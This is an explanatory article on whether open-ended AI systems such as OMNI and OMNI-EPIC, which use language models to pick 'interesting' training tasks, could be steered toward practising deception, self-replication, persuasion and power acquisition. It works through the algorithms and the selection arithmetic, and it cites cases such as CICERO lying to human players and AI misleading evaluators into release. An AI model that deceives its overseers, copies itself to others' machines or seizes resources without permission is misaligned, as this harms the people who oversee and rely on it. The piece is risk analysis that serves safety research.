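# Whether choosing tasks by human interest pushes open-ended AI systems toward dangerous capabilities

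## Open-ended systems and how human interest is used to choose their tasks

Open-endedness is a field of artificial intelligence (AI) research on systems that keep producing new things without settling on a final result. Biological evolution is the standard example. Human technology is another, since each invention makes further inventions possible and nobody fixed the goal in advance. Researchers in the field want to build software that does the same. An open-ended AI system picks or invents a task, learns it, and then picks or invents another, ideally for as long as the computers run, whereas an ordinary one trains toward a single target, such as winning at chess.

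Since 2023, some of these systems have used a language model to choose their tasks. Language models learn from human writing, which includes a good deal about what excites or bores people, so researchers can ask one which tasks people would find interesting and train the system on those. If people find deception, self-replication, persuasion and acquiring power interesting, a system that follows human interest may practise them more than it otherwise would. How serious this safety concern is depends largely on how the tasks are selected.

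### What makes a system open-ended

Researchers used the term "open-ended" loosely for decades before a group at Google DeepMind gave it a formal definition. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) call a system open-ended, from the perspective of an observer, if and only if the sequence of artifacts it produces is both novel and learnable. An artifact can be anything the system produces, such as an aircraft design, a strategy for the game of Go, or a newly trained agent. The observer uses the artifacts seen up to time t to predict the artifact that will arrive at a later time T. A loss function, ℓ(t, T), measures the prediction's error, and E stands for the average over chance.

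The condition for novelty is

∀t, ∀T > t, ∃T′ > T: E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

In words: freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment and pick any future artifact, and there is always a later one that the observer would predict worse. The condition for learnability is

∀T, ∀t < T, ∀t′ with t < t′ < T: E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Here the artifact stays fixed and the observer's knowledge grows. The more of the history the observer has seen, the better the prediction.

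Two imaginary televisions show why the definition requires both novelty and learnability. A television that displays random static is learnable at first, as the observer works out the statistics of the noise, but after that the screen gets no harder to predict, so it is no longer novel. A television that switches every so often to an arbitrary new channel keeps supplying novelty, but the old channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it isn't learnable. Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse would find the designs novel but learn nothing from them, and an alien with vast aerospace knowledge would understand them but find nothing new. The system is open-ended for a student of aerospace engineering.

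Hughes and colleagues represent interestingness through the observer's choice of loss function, not in either inequality. The interesting parts of an artifact are the features the observer has decided are useful to learn about. For example, a student who cares about lift would score predictions of wing shape and ignore the paint. The observer must fix the loss in advance, without knowing the system. Otherwise, the observer could discard the system's output and grade artifacts it made itself.

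Real systems satisfy the definition only for a while. AdA, an agent that DeepMind trained in a simulated world with 25 billion possible task variants, showed new abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off. Hughes and colleagues therefore call it finitely open-ended. Later work has kept the core of the definition. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), for instance, describes an open-ended system as one that continuously generates novel and learnable challenges.

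According to Hughes and colleagues, humans are the most important observers in AI research because the aim is to produce things of value to people. Neither of the two inequalities includes value or harm, so a system that produced increasingly ingenious frauds could satisfy both. Hughes and colleagues treat guidance toward knowledge that benefits humanity as a requirement in addition to open-endedness.

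### Why learning progress is not enough

A household robot that can train on any task someone could describe in a sentence has infinitely many to choose from. Most tasks drawn at random are currently too hard for it, and it can already do many of the others. Someone writing a curriculum by hand would have to know the relative difficulty of every task and keep adjusting to what the robot had learned. Task selection, the step at which a learning system chooses what to train on next, therefore needs an automatic rule.

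One such rule is to follow learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on a task. A rate that stays at zero suggests the task is too hard, and a rate that has levelled off near one suggests the agent has mastered it. A changing rate means practice is having an effect. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) adapted a version of this rule that Ingmar Kanitscheider and colleagues developed for the video game Minecraft in 2021.

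At regular intervals the algorithm tests the agent on every task. It rescales each success rate so that random actions score 0 and perfect performance scores 1, a correction that Zhang and colleagues added. It then keeps two moving averages. The recent average, r, moves a tenth of the way toward each new test result. The gradual average, g, moves a tenth of the way toward r and so lags behind it. Learning progress is the gap between them after a reweighting f:

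LP = |f(r) − f(g)|, where f(p) = 0.9p / (p + 0.1(1 − 2p))

The reweighting magnifies changes at low success rates. A rise from 0.1 to 0.2 becomes 0.19, while a rise from 0.8 to 0.9 becomes less than 0.02. Because the formula takes the absolute value of the change, a task the agent is forgetting also scores highly, so the agent practices it again.

Suppose the rescaled success rate on some task jumps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there. After ten tests, the average r has reached 0.33 and the average g only 0.15, which gives a learning progress of about 0.20. After fifty tests, r is 0.50 and g is 0.48, learning progress has dropped to about 0.005, and the algorithm mostly chooses other tasks.

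An agent that chooses tasks by learning progress can keep choosing trivial variations of the same task, because the measure tracks whether the agent is improving and not whether the task is worth learning. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that endlessly rearranges silverware into slightly new configurations. Each configuration is a little unfamiliar, so the agent's success rate starts low and rises with practice, which counts as learning progress. When the rate levels off, the agent can move on to another configuration. In an environment with endless minor variants, it can keep improving forever while hardly widening its range of skills.

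Researchers had long looked for a formula that would supply the missing information. Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026) review the main candidates in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*. A learner rewarded for seeking out rare situations tends to visit all situations equally often, and then its learning stagnates. A learner rewarded for its own prediction errors gets stuck watching the television static, which never becomes predictable. Zhang and colleagues attribute such failures to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. They conclude that a hand-written criterion is unlikely to work, and compare interestingness to obscenity, of which US Supreme Court Justice Potter Stewart said, "I know it when I see it".

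### How OMNI selects a task

OMNI is short for "Open-endedness via Models of human Notions of Interestingness". Zhang and colleagues used a foundation model instead of a formula. A foundation model is a large model trained on broad human-made data and then put to many uses. Researchers prompt it to judge which tasks people would find interesting, and Zhang and colleagues call a foundation model in this role a model of interestingness. "Interesting" here means roughly worthwhile to learn and sufficiently novel. Hughes and colleagues use the word differently, for whatever features an observer has chosen to predict. In OMNI it describes a judgment about a whole task, derived from text that people wrote.

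In the version for a fixed list of tasks, the algorithm runs through these steps:

1. It tests the agent on all tasks and turns learning progress into a sampling weight for each. To do this it standardises the scores (subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation) and passes them through a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1.
2. It puts the task with the highest success rate into an "interesting" set.
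3. It sends a language model a prompt that lists the tasks in this set as things the agent can already do well, together with all tasks not yet sorted. The language model marks each unsorted task as interesting or not.
4. It moves the rejected tasks into a "boring" set, adds the unsorted task with the next highest success rate to the interesting set, and repeats the query until no task remains unsorted.
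5. It multiplies the weight of every boring task by 0.001 and leaves the other weights alone.
6. It divides all weights by their sum, so that they become probabilities, and draws training tasks accordingly until the next round of tests.

If the agent is best at collecting wood, for example, "collect wood" enters the interesting set first. The language model then rejects "collect 2 wood" through "collect 10 wood", and the next task added is a different one, such as placing a table. Whether a task counts as interesting therefore depends on what the agent can already do. Mastered tasks can stay in the interesting set without taking up much training time, because the agent's learning progress on them is low.

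The factor of 0.001 gives the language model's judgements a large influence on training. A boring task would need a thousand times the learning-progress weight of an interesting one to come up equally often. If the agent is progressing equally fast on 15 interesting and 90 boring tasks, learning progress alone would give the interesting ones 14 per cent of the training, but the factor raises their share to more than 99 per cent. Learning progress still restricts the agent to tasks at its own level, but the language model's judgements almost entirely determine which of those tasks it practises. Any bias in those judgements of what people find interesting therefore passes more or less directly into the agent's training.

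### The Crafter experiment

Zhang and colleagues ran their main test in Crafter, a two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft in which a player gathers materials and makes tools, some of which require other tools first. They removed the survival part of the game and kept 15 tasks, which they defined as interesting. They then added 90 boring tasks, all numerical repeats such as collecting several pieces of wood, and 1,023 "extremely challenging" tasks. The challenging tasks served only as a distraction. The researchers assumed that the agent always failed at them and recorded a success rate of zero.

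The study compared three ways of choosing tasks: uniform sampling, learning progress alone, and learning progress with GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, as the model of interestingness. Each method ran ten times with different random seeds, for 100 million time steps per run. A task counted as learned once the agent succeeded at it at least 20 per cent of the time, a lenient standard. The figures are medians over the ten runs.

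| Method | Interesting tasks learned (of 15) | All tasks learned | Average success on interesting tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 3 | 4 | 0.10 |
| Learning progress alone | 9 | 55 | 0.52 |
| OMNI | 14 | 82 | 0.78 |

OMNI also learned more of the boring tasks, although it hardly sampled them. An agent has to collect wood, stone and iron many times while learning to make an iron pickaxe. Zhang and colleagues also built an "oracle", a filter with the correct labels written in by hand, and OMNI performed almost as well.

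The advantage over learning progress is large and consistent, but it depends on a narrow kind of judgement. The prompt to GPT-3 contained three worked examples, each of which labelled repeats of a task the player could already do as "False", so the prompt already contained the pattern. In a shorter set of runs, Zhang and colleagues replaced the language model with a much simpler program that converts task descriptions into numerical vectors and groups similar ones. It did just as well as GPT-3 on plain repeats, and fell behind only when the boring tasks also included compounds such as "collect wood and make stone pickaxe", which require recognising that a longer description adds no new skill. The Crafter results show that a language model can recognise redundancy, even when doing so takes a little reasoning. The game offers almost no scope for a fascination with deceit or power to appear.

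Another variant showed that what people find interesting can differ from what the agent needs to learn. Zhang and colleagues added synonyms, so that "gather wood" and "collect wood" appeared as separate tasks with the same success condition. GPT-3 rejected the synonyms as repeats, as most people would, but the agent had no knowledge of language and had to learn each phrase from scratch. Across all tasks, OMNI learned 307, hardly more than the 302 learned using learning progress alone. The total rose to 393 when the researchers, who knew about the agent's limitation, explained it in the prompt.

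OMNI also did better than learning progress alone in BabyAI, a grid world with written instructions, where it learned 8 of 1,364 tasks and learning progress alone learned 4. In a third environment, a simulated kitchen called AI2-THOR, Zhang and colleagues dropped the fixed list of tasks. GPT-4 received the tasks that the agent could and could not yet do, proposed three new ones at a time, and wrote the code that checked for success. OMNI learned 13 tasks there, learning progress learned 2, and uniform sampling learned none. However, the two rival methods drew from randomly generated tasks, most of them far too difficult, while GPT-4 was instructed to propose tasks that were learnable as well as interesting. Some of OMNI's advantage, possibly most of it, may therefore have come from easier tasks rather than more interesting ones.

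The language model could only promote or demote tasks on a list that people had written for Crafter, but it supplied the tasks itself in the AI2-THOR kitchen experiment.

Zhang and colleagues expected Goodhart's law to apply to their method too. They predicted that a model of interestingness would develop pathologies once another system, such as a task generator, was optimised to score well on it. They suggested correcting the model regularly with human feedback, partly to avoid dangerous tasks.

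### OMNI-EPIC

The successor system, *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024), adds "Environments Programmed in Code". A language model writes both the description of a task and the code for the simulated world in which the agent will attempt it.

The system keeps an archive of learned and failed tasks, which starts with three descriptions that the researchers supplied. In each cycle it picks a task from the archive at random and retrieves the most similar ones, up to five learned and five failed. Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Opus uses these to describe a new task in plain English. Faldor and colleagues chose similar tasks so that old tasks could act as stepping stones, intermediate results that bring later ones within reach. In a second query, Claude 3 Opus turns the description into a Python program for a physics simulator. The program defines the objects and how they move,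 the reward that the agent trains on, and the conditions that end an attempt. If the code does not run, the system sends the error message back to the language model so it can fix the code.

Before training begins, the new task has to pass a check for interest. OpenAI's GPT-4o compares it with the ten most similar tasks in the archive, and the system discards it if GPT-4o classifies it as uninteresting. Faldor and colleagues added this second filter because the generator is shown only a small part of the archive and may repeat a task it was not shown, and because language models are often better at evaluating ideas than at producing good ones. They compare the check to a researcher searching the literature to see whether an idea is new. If the task passes, a simulated robot trains on it, starting from what it learned on the closest earlier task, and separate generated code tests whether it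 succeeded. The system can revise a failed task, for instance by making it easier, before filing it in the archive as a failure.

The wording of the prompts matters for the safety question, because it sets out what "interesting" means to the system. In the check after generation, a task qualifies if any one of five descriptions fits:

- it is novel compared to the old tasks
- it is "creative or surprising"
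- it is "fun or engaging to watch"
- it is not too easy for the robot's current skills
- it is "useful according to humans, making it worth learning"

A task can pass in any of five ways, one of which is being useful. It can also pass solely because people would enjoy watching it. The prompt for the task generator is similar, but lists entertainment as an optional extra. It also includes an instruction that designs should not harm humans and should fit human values. The prompt for the later check does not include this instruction.

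To measure what interest contributes, Faldor and colleagues ran the system with the request for interesting tasks removed from the generator's prompt and the later check switched off. The full system produced a significantly more diverse set of tasks in three long runs, which skipped training and assumed that the robot would succeed at every task. In five shorter runs with real training, it also scored higher on a count of new tasks created and solved. It did so even when the count wasn't limited to tasks that a foundation model rated as interesting, a limit that favours a system built around such ratings. This is better evidence than the kitchen experiment, because both versions used a language model to invent tasks and differed only in their attention to interest. How much the later check contributes on its own is unclear. In the one training run described in detail, the robot learned 16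 tasks and failed at 6, and the check rejected only one. This suggests that most of the selection happens earlier, when the generator proposes tasks.

The simulator and the robot limited the tasks to physical ones that were fairly harmless. The robot could move, turn and jump, and it had no one to communicate with. Faldor and colleagues regard this restriction as temporary. Python can in principle express any computable environment, and they suggest that a future version could write arbitrary code, install or modify other simulators, or build new ones. Such a system could set itself tasks that involve language, other agents or computer networks, and a model that predicts what people find interesting would then be choosing from a much wider range of tasks.

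These experiments used language models that have since been overtaken, but work on the underlying ideas continues. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) proposes a new formal definition, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) cites OMNI-EPIC on automatic curricula. Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI's approach works in practice but doubt that it will generalise, because what a person would learn most from next may not be what a machine would learn most from.

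## The argument that interest favours dangerous capabilities, stated premise by premise

OMNI chooses which tasks the agent practises based on learning progress and a foundation model's judgement of how interesting the tasks are, so a bias toward dangerous tasks in that judgement could affect what the agent learns to do. The safety argument has five premises linking what people find interesting to what the trained system can do. No published paper or forum post appears to make the full argument, so the version here combines claims that different researchers made separately.

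### The four capabilities

| Capability | Definition | Harmless instance | Harmful instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | Producing output that misrepresents what the system internally represents as true, where this gives it an advantage | Bluffing at cards | Misleading an overseer about what the system is doing |
| Self-replication | Making a working copy of itself, by obtaining computing resources and running the code that starts another instance | A program that copies itself inside a sandbox, a sealed-off test environment | A program that spreads to other people's machines |
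| Persuasion | Changing what people believe or do by communicating with them | Winning a debating contest | Talking an employee into revealing a password |
| Acquisition of power | Gaining resources, access or control over what others can do | Taking territory in a strategy game | Taking over servers without permission |

The definition of deception follows *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which requires a mismatch between a model's internal representations and its output. Honest mistakes and behaviour that merely surprises people don't count. The definition of self-replication follows *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a work on persuasion and deception by language models that also describes harmful uses of persuasion, such as obtaining passwords to systems that control money or critical infrastructure. Persuasion has its own entry because it can work entirely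 through true statements, although a typical scam uses both persuasion and deception.

In each row, the harmless and the harmful instance draw on much the same ability. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reproduces messages that show CICERO, an AI system Meta built to play the board game Diplomacy, planning deception, betraying human players and telling them outright lies. Diplomacy players expect this of each other, and a foundation model could reasonably rate the game as worth learning. *AI Deception* (2023) describes the harmful counterpart, in which a malicious system deceives its developers and evaluators into releasing it.

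The breadth of the definition of a "dangerous task" affects which part of the argument is hardest to defend. A broad definition counts any task that trains one of the four abilities, including card games. This makes it easy to believe that an interest-guided system will choose dangerous tasks, but harder to believe that each one contributes to real danger. A narrow definition, limited to tasks such as deceiving a human supervisor, has the opposite effect. The broad definition suits the argument better because a system is more likely to set itself a bluffing game than an exercise in fooling its supervisors.

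### Capability and disposition

A capability is something a system can do, while a disposition is a tendency to do it unasked. A manipulative person might be able to cry on cue, but an actor with the same capability needn't be manipulative.

The literature uses the same words for capabilities and behaviours. *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) sorts the actions of AI systems in moral dilemmas into risky behaviours. It defines deception as deliberately misleading humans about the system's capabilities, intentions or actions to achieve the system's own goals, and power-seeking as expanding the system's capabilities, resources or control without authorisation. An agent that has learned to bluff at cards has the capability that *The AI Risk Spectrum* defines but has shown neither behaviour, because these definitions also depend on motive and permission.

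The argument about interest supports only a conclusion about capability. For harm to follow, the system must also be disposed to use the capability, or a person must direct it to. The capability still matters by itself, because someone could misuse it later and because it changes which strategies are advantageous. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) notes that systems with the capacity to deceive have strategic advantages over models restricted to honesty.

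### The five premises

1. People find tasks that involve these four capabilities interesting more often than they find other tasks interesting.
2. Foundation models reproduce that judgement when researchers ask them what people would find interesting.
3. The filter therefore gives such tasks more training than they would otherwise get.
4. That training produces an ability the system can use outside the training task.
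5. Nothing else in the system blocks the tasks or removes the ability.

The claim about people holds only if they rate deception as interesting more often than the tasks that compete with it for training time, such as building a bridge or playing the violin. Otherwise, an accurate model of their interests would not favour dangerous tasks, and might even disfavour them. People can also enjoy a story about a swindler without thinking that swindling is worth learning. OMNI's working definition of "interesting" covers only what is worth learning, whereas the check in OMNI-EPIC also accepts tasks that are fun to watch.

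Zhang and colleagues built OMNI on the assumption that foundation models share human judgements of interest. *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) observes that agents of this type rely on a foundation model's judgements without comparing them with what people select. If the models differ from people, human fascination with deceit is weak evidence of what the system will practise. A model could still overrate dangerous tasks for another reason, perhaps because its training data contains so much crime fiction. The remedy would then be a model that copies human judgement more faithfully, but this would make the problem worse if people have the bias themselves.

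Both claims could be true and the filter could still fail to increase dangerous training. The robot in OMNI-EPIC, for example, couldn't practise persuasion because its world contained nobody to persuade. Dangerous tasks may also be too hard for the agent, so that its learning progress on them stays near zero, and so does their weight. The right comparison is with the same system with the filter switched off. If that system practised deception just as much, because deceiving opponents wins games, human interest would not be the cause.

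Even if the extra training happens, it is dangerous only if the resulting ability carries over to other settings. An agent that bluffs well in one simulated card game, against opponents that all play alike, may have learned a few winning moves and nothing about misleading a person, in which case the training wasted computing time but harmed nobody.

The last premise fails if some safeguard works, such as a check for harm, a person who reviews new tasks, or safety training after the open-ended phase. The argument would then give developers a reason to keep the safeguard, but not to avoid interest-guided systems. Removing abilities afterwards is difficult, though, because developers can hardly target an ability they don't know about, and *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* warns that unintended latent capabilities may come to light only during deployment. A filter on tasks partly avoids this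 problem because it uses the task's description and doesn't require knowing what the agent has learned.

The conclusion needs all five premises. Someone who gave each premise an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones hold, would give all five together about a 33% chance. The argument could still matter at that level of confidence, but how much it matters depends heavily on how strongly the filter acts.

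### How far a filter can shift training

Let the odds of a dangerous task be the share of training that goes to dangerous tasks divided by the share that goes to ordinary ones. The selection ratio, R, is the average sampling weight of dangerous tasks divided by the average weight of ordinary tasks. Then

odds after selection = odds before selection × R

If R is above 1, selection favours the dangerous tasks. Suppose the agent is progressing equally fast on all tasks, and the foundation model calls a fraction d of the dangerous tasks and a fraction o of the ordinary ones interesting. With OMNI's weight of 0.001 for boring tasks,

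R = (d + 0.001(1 − d)) / (o + 0.001(1 − o))

which is very nearly d/o unless o is tiny.

In an invented example, an agent could learn 10,000 tasks, of which 100 are dangerous. The foundation model rates 60 per cent of the dangerous tasks and 20 per cent of the ordinary ones as interesting. Interesting tasks have a weight of 1 and the rest have a weight of 0.001. The dangerous tasks then have a total weight of 60 + 40 × 0.001 = 60.04, and the ordinary ones have 1,980 + 7,920 × 0.001 = 1,987.92. The dangerous share of training rises from 1 per cent to 60.04 / 2,047.96, or about 2.9 per cent. The selection ratio, which is the average weight of a dangerous task divided by that of an ordinary one, is 0.6004 / 0.2008, or about 3.

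In this example, interesting tasks get about 4.9 times their former training, whether they are dangerous or ordinary. Dangerous tasks' share of training grows because the filter discards four fifths of the ordinary tasks but only two fifths of the dangerous ones. The 40 dangerous tasks that sound dull drop to about a two-hundredth of their former training. Some routes to power are tedious, such as filing repeated requests for access to computer systems, and a filter for interest would make an agent worse at those.

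If the model rates a fifth of the ordinary tasks as interesting, the ratio R can't exceed 5, even if it rates every dangerous task as interesting, and the dangerous share can't rise above 4.8 per cent in one round. Differences in learning progress can raise or lower R. If the agent progresses half as fast on dangerous tasks, their average weight halves, R falls to about 1.5, and the dangerous share is 1.5 per cent after the round.

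Larger shifts require repeated selection. Suppose that after each round the system replaces its 10,000 tasks with variants of the ones it selected, and that a variant is dangerous only if its parent was, and always if so. Each round then multiplies the odds that a task is dangerous by R. The dangerous share is about 8 per cent after two rounds and about 21 per cent after three.

| Selection ratio | Dangerous share after one round | After three rounds |
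|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 7.5% |
| 3 | 2.9% | 21% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 56% |

A moderate bias therefore becomes serious only where new tasks are based on old ones. The version of OMNI with a fixed task list recomputes its weights from the same list after each set of tests, so the bias doesn't compound. OMNI-EPIC is closer to the compounding case, because its language model is given similar earlier tasks when it generates a new one. But new tasks are unlikely all to be variants of selected ones. If only half were variants and the other half were fresh, with 1 per cent of the fresh tasks dangerous, as at the start, three rounds would raise the share of dangerous tasks to about 9 per cent instead of 21.

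### Why a filter for novelty pushes the other way

The compounding example leaves out novelty, which these filters also require. GPT-3 rejected repeats of familiar tasks in Crafter, and the filters would often reject variants of a dangerous task too. For example, bluffing at poker for larger stakes is a repeat once the agent can bluff for small stakes.

Suppose the same invented 10,000 tasks fall into 500 kinds with 20 variants each, and that 5 kinds are dangerous and 495 ordinary. The model again finds 60 per cent of the dangerous kinds and 20 per cent of the ordinary kinds interesting, but it accepts only one task of each. That leaves 3 dangerous tasks and 99 ordinary ones at full weight. Including the small weights of all the other tasks, the dangerous share is about 2.8 per cent, nearly the same as before. In later rounds, new variants of the selected tasks count as boring, so the share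 stays near 2.8 per cent instead of climbing to 21 per cent. A filter that requires novelty therefore leads the system to visit each kind of task once and discourages it from concentrating on any one kind.

How much protection this gives depends on what the model counts as the same kind of task. A bluff at cards, a feint in football and a false bid in an auction all train the skill of working out what an opponent believes and supplying misleading evidence. But they look like different tasks, and a model could accept each of them as new. It would then be making the reverse of GPT-3's error with synonyms in Crafter, by treating tasks that train the same ability as different, and the system could practise deception many times under different names.

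Some abilities may not need many rounds of training. A program that has learned to copy itself to a new machine may be able to do so again. A novelty filter limits how often the agent returns to an ability, but it also frees training time for kinds of task the agent has never tried, including dangerous ones. A system that runs for long enough would try most of the things people find interesting.

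### Earlier versions of the concern

The worry that a broad search will find harmful things predates models of interestingness. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) is the closest published precursor of the argument, and Clune and Lehman later co-authored OMNI. The paper distinguishes three levels at which the products of an open-ended search can depart from what its designer wanted. The ideal objective is what the designer hopes for, which implicitly includes safety. The explicit incentives are the pressures the algorithm actually applies. Agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue, if those agents can learn.

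Ecoffet and colleagues illustrate the levels with biological evolution. They suppose that its ideal objective was beneficial general intelligence. Its explicit incentive was only to survive and reproduce. Human desires differ from both. For example, hunger kept our ancestors fed, but in rich countries more people now die of obesity or drug addiction than of starvation.

In OMNI, the ideal objective is an agent with many worthwhile skills that harms nobody, and the explicit incentives are the task-sampling weights. The first three premises describe how the foundation model's judgement could tilt these weights toward deception, and so away from the ideal objective. Agent incentives concern whether the trained agent then has deception as a goal.

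Ecoffet and colleagues expect open-ended search to be harder to control than ordinary training, because its explicit incentives are a guess about which conditions will lead to good results. A model of interestingness probably narrows the gap between the incentives and the results a designer wants, since "worthwhile to learn" is much closer to those results than "survive and reproduce". They also think agents can depart from the explicit incentives in welcome ways. Humans evolved reason because it helped them survive, but used it to question their own desires and to pursue justice and creativity. Since incentives shape character only indirectly, selection that favours deceptive skills needn't produce a deceptive character, but a good character is also hard to guarantee.

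Ecoffet and colleagues compare the choice facing designers to two societies that are both trying to develop a particular technology. In one, researchers follow every intellectual interest and share all their findings. In the other, a central agency controls what scientists work on and what they may tell each other. The controlled society would probably make much less progress, but the free one might publish things that should stay secret, such as how to make more effective biological or nuclear weapons. They don't recommend either society, and use the comparison to show that nobody knows how to design a system of innovation with the greatest benefit and the least risk.

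The danger in the free society comes from breadth and openness. Its researchers would discover weapons even if they found them no more interesting than anything else, so the danger exists even at a selection ratio of 1. The argument about human interest adds the more specific claim that the ratio is above 1. Evidence that a wide-ranging system sometimes learns dangerous things would support the older worry about breadth and openness, but it wouldn't settle whether the ratio is above 1.

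Later papers come closer to the newer claim. Hughes and colleagues warn that without direction, open-ended AI could create dual-use dangers, meaning that people could use its helpful discoveries to cause harm. They consider the danger greater when a system acts directly in its environment. They also propose using foundation models to provide direction, because these models can steer exploration toward what humans find novel and interesting. The argument about interest challenges this proposal, since such steering might lead toward some of the dangers.

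Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, raise the possibility that models of interestingness are misaligned with human values, which could lead to artifacts that are uninformative, misleading or narrowly repetitive. They also note that designers may encode their values wrongly and so lead a system to favour undesired outcomes systematically. Together these points come close to the premise that the filter increases dangerous training. However, Sheth and colleagues don't connect interest with the four capabilities, and the problem they describe arises when a model fails to represent what people value. In the argument about interest, a model could represent human interest perfectly and still cause problems, because people can be interested in things they would not want an AI system to be good at.

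Kenneth Stanley, another co-author of OMNI, touched on this gap in a debate with Liron Shapira on Shapira's podcast, Doom Debates. *Liron Shapira vs Ken Stanley on Doom Debates*, a LessWrong review, quotes Stanley as calling open-endedness "a different kind of danger" and paraphrases him as saying that some things will be interesting but dangerous. That claim is weaker than the argument needs, because it doesn't imply that dangerous things are interesting more often than other things.

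A better-known objection to curiosity in AI is about what a finished system would want. Elon Musk suggested that a maximally curious AI would be good for humanity because humans are interesting. In *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (Astral Codex Ten, 2023), Scott Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this is rarely good for the flies. A curious AI might find human suffering as interesting as human flourishing, or learn all it wanted about people and move on. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, similarly argues that happy, free humans are not an efficient means of producing truths for a superintelligence that cares about truth above all else. In OMNI, by contrast, the task-selection procedure judges what is interesting and the agent trains on the tasks it selects, so the agent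 could become skilled at deception without being curious about anything.

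## Whether people, and models trained on their writing, find these capabilities interesting

An interest filter can favour dangerous tasks only if the judge behind it does. The concern therefore assumes that people find tasks involving deception, self-replication, persuasion or acquiring power interesting more often than other tasks, and that language models repeat this preference when researchers ask them. Psychologists have gathered evidence close to the first assumption for decades, and since 2023 several groups have compared language models with people. Most of this research measures what people remember, retell or rate highly. This differs slightly from what they consider worth learning to do, which is what a task filter depends on.

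### Three meanings of "interesting"

When people call something interesting, they usually mean either that it is gripping to hear about, like a robbery, or that it is worth learning to do, like first aid. Machine-learning theorists use a third meaning, in which a thing is interesting if studying it would help a learner, human or not, make better sense of what it has already observed. Herrmann and Schmidhuber define interest in roughly this way. Their definition depends on what the learner already knows, so the same puzzle can be interesting to one machine and useless to another. They allow that all general intelligences might one day agree on what is interesting, but they see no reason to assume that current language models already have this universal sense.

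The claim that deception is "intrinsically interesting" could mean three things, and the safety argument works differently under each. If deception is interesting to every learner, a system will tend to practise it with or without a model of human taste, so removing that model wouldn't help. If deception is only gripping to hear about, a language model that judges what is worth learning has no particular reason to choose it. The third meaning, which the argument's premises need, is that people regard capabilities like this as worth learning to do. Whether a capability is gripping to hear about matters directly only for filters like the one in OMNI-EPIC, which also accept tasks that are fun to watch.

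In everyday use, even specialists mix the different meanings of "interesting". Tanswell and Inglis (2025), in *Interesting and Important Mathematics*, examined what mathematical writers describe as "interesting" or "important" and found that they apply the words to a wide variety of things, well beyond definitions, theorems and proofs. Language models learn from all these uses, so a prompt that only asks for interesting tasks doesn't determine which meaning the model will use.

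### What holds people's attention

Psychologists often explain interest by two quick judgements, or appraisals. A person finds something interesting when they judge that it is new or complex and that they can understand it. Paul Silvia developed this account from Daniel Berlyne's work on curiosity. *A Matter of Interest* (Mishra, Machino and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments that linked interest to complexity, novelty and incongruity by studying students' reactions to irregular patterns and complex shapes.

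The account closely resembles Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which also combines novelty with learnability. It contains nothing about danger. Under this account, a swindle is interesting because it breaks the listener's expectations and then makes sense, but a magic trick does the same. The account also implies that interest depends on the audience, so a program that copies itself from machine to machine may baffle most people but absorb a programmer.

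Evidence for a special attraction to harmful things comes mainly from transmission chains, a laboratory version of the telephone game. One participant reads a story and retells it, the next reads and retells that version, and researchers count which details survive. *From Storytelling to Facebook* reports an experiment with 1,080 participants from the UK. It used 120 chains of three people for each of three kinds of content (negative, disgusting and threatening). Half the chains received a story with a detail of that kind, and the other half received the same story with a neutral detail instead. In one story, 500 people caught an infectious disease at a hospital, and the disgusting version named contaminated faeces as the likely source. Because the two versions differ in only one detail, any difference in how well they survive must come from that detail or from chance.

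A review of such research, *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study of cultural evolution*, reports that negative information survives better than positive information as it passes along chains, and social information better than nonsocial. The usual explanation is evolutionary. Researchers argue that overlooking a threat tends to do more harm than overlooking a benefit, and that people who live in groups gain from knowing who is doing what with whom. Berl, Samarasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Prestige and content biases together shape the cultural transmission of narratives*, had speakers tell a creation story in a high-prestige or low-prestige regional accent and found that both content and prestige affected what was passed on.

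These experiments show a bias in what people remember and pass on, which differs from what they want to learn. Someone who remembers that a brand of running shoe causes sprained ankles wants to avoid the shoe. Similarly, many people who follow news about scams want to recognise scams, not run them. The distinction may matter less for an AI system, since an agent that trains to detect lies could learn a lot about what makes a lie convincing. The experiments also compare details within a story, such as a theft and a pleasant surprise, whereas the first premise compares whole activities, such as deceiving people and building bridges.

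The preference for social information may matter more to the argument than the preference for threats. Deception, persuasion and many forms of power involve other people, so a social bias would raise three of the four capabilities above many ordinary tasks that can be done alone, such as bridge-building and violin practice. But it would raise teaching, comforting a friend and settling a quarrel just as much, so it would push less toward danger than a taste for harm would.

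### The four capabilities, one by one

Many people practise deception for pleasure. Poker rewards bluffing, and in party games such as Mafia, a few players lie about who they are while the rest try to expose them. The popularity of these games supports the premise better than the popularity of crime novels does, because players spend hours getting better at deception. But chess, swimming and crosswords are popular too, so the games don't show that people find deception more interesting than the average task. Most people would also distinguish between bluffing an opponent who has agreed to the game and misleading someone who hasn't. Many would enjoy hearing how someone fooled a supervisor, but few would consider that worth learning to do. For deception, then, the premise is plausible mainly under the broad definition of a dangerous task.

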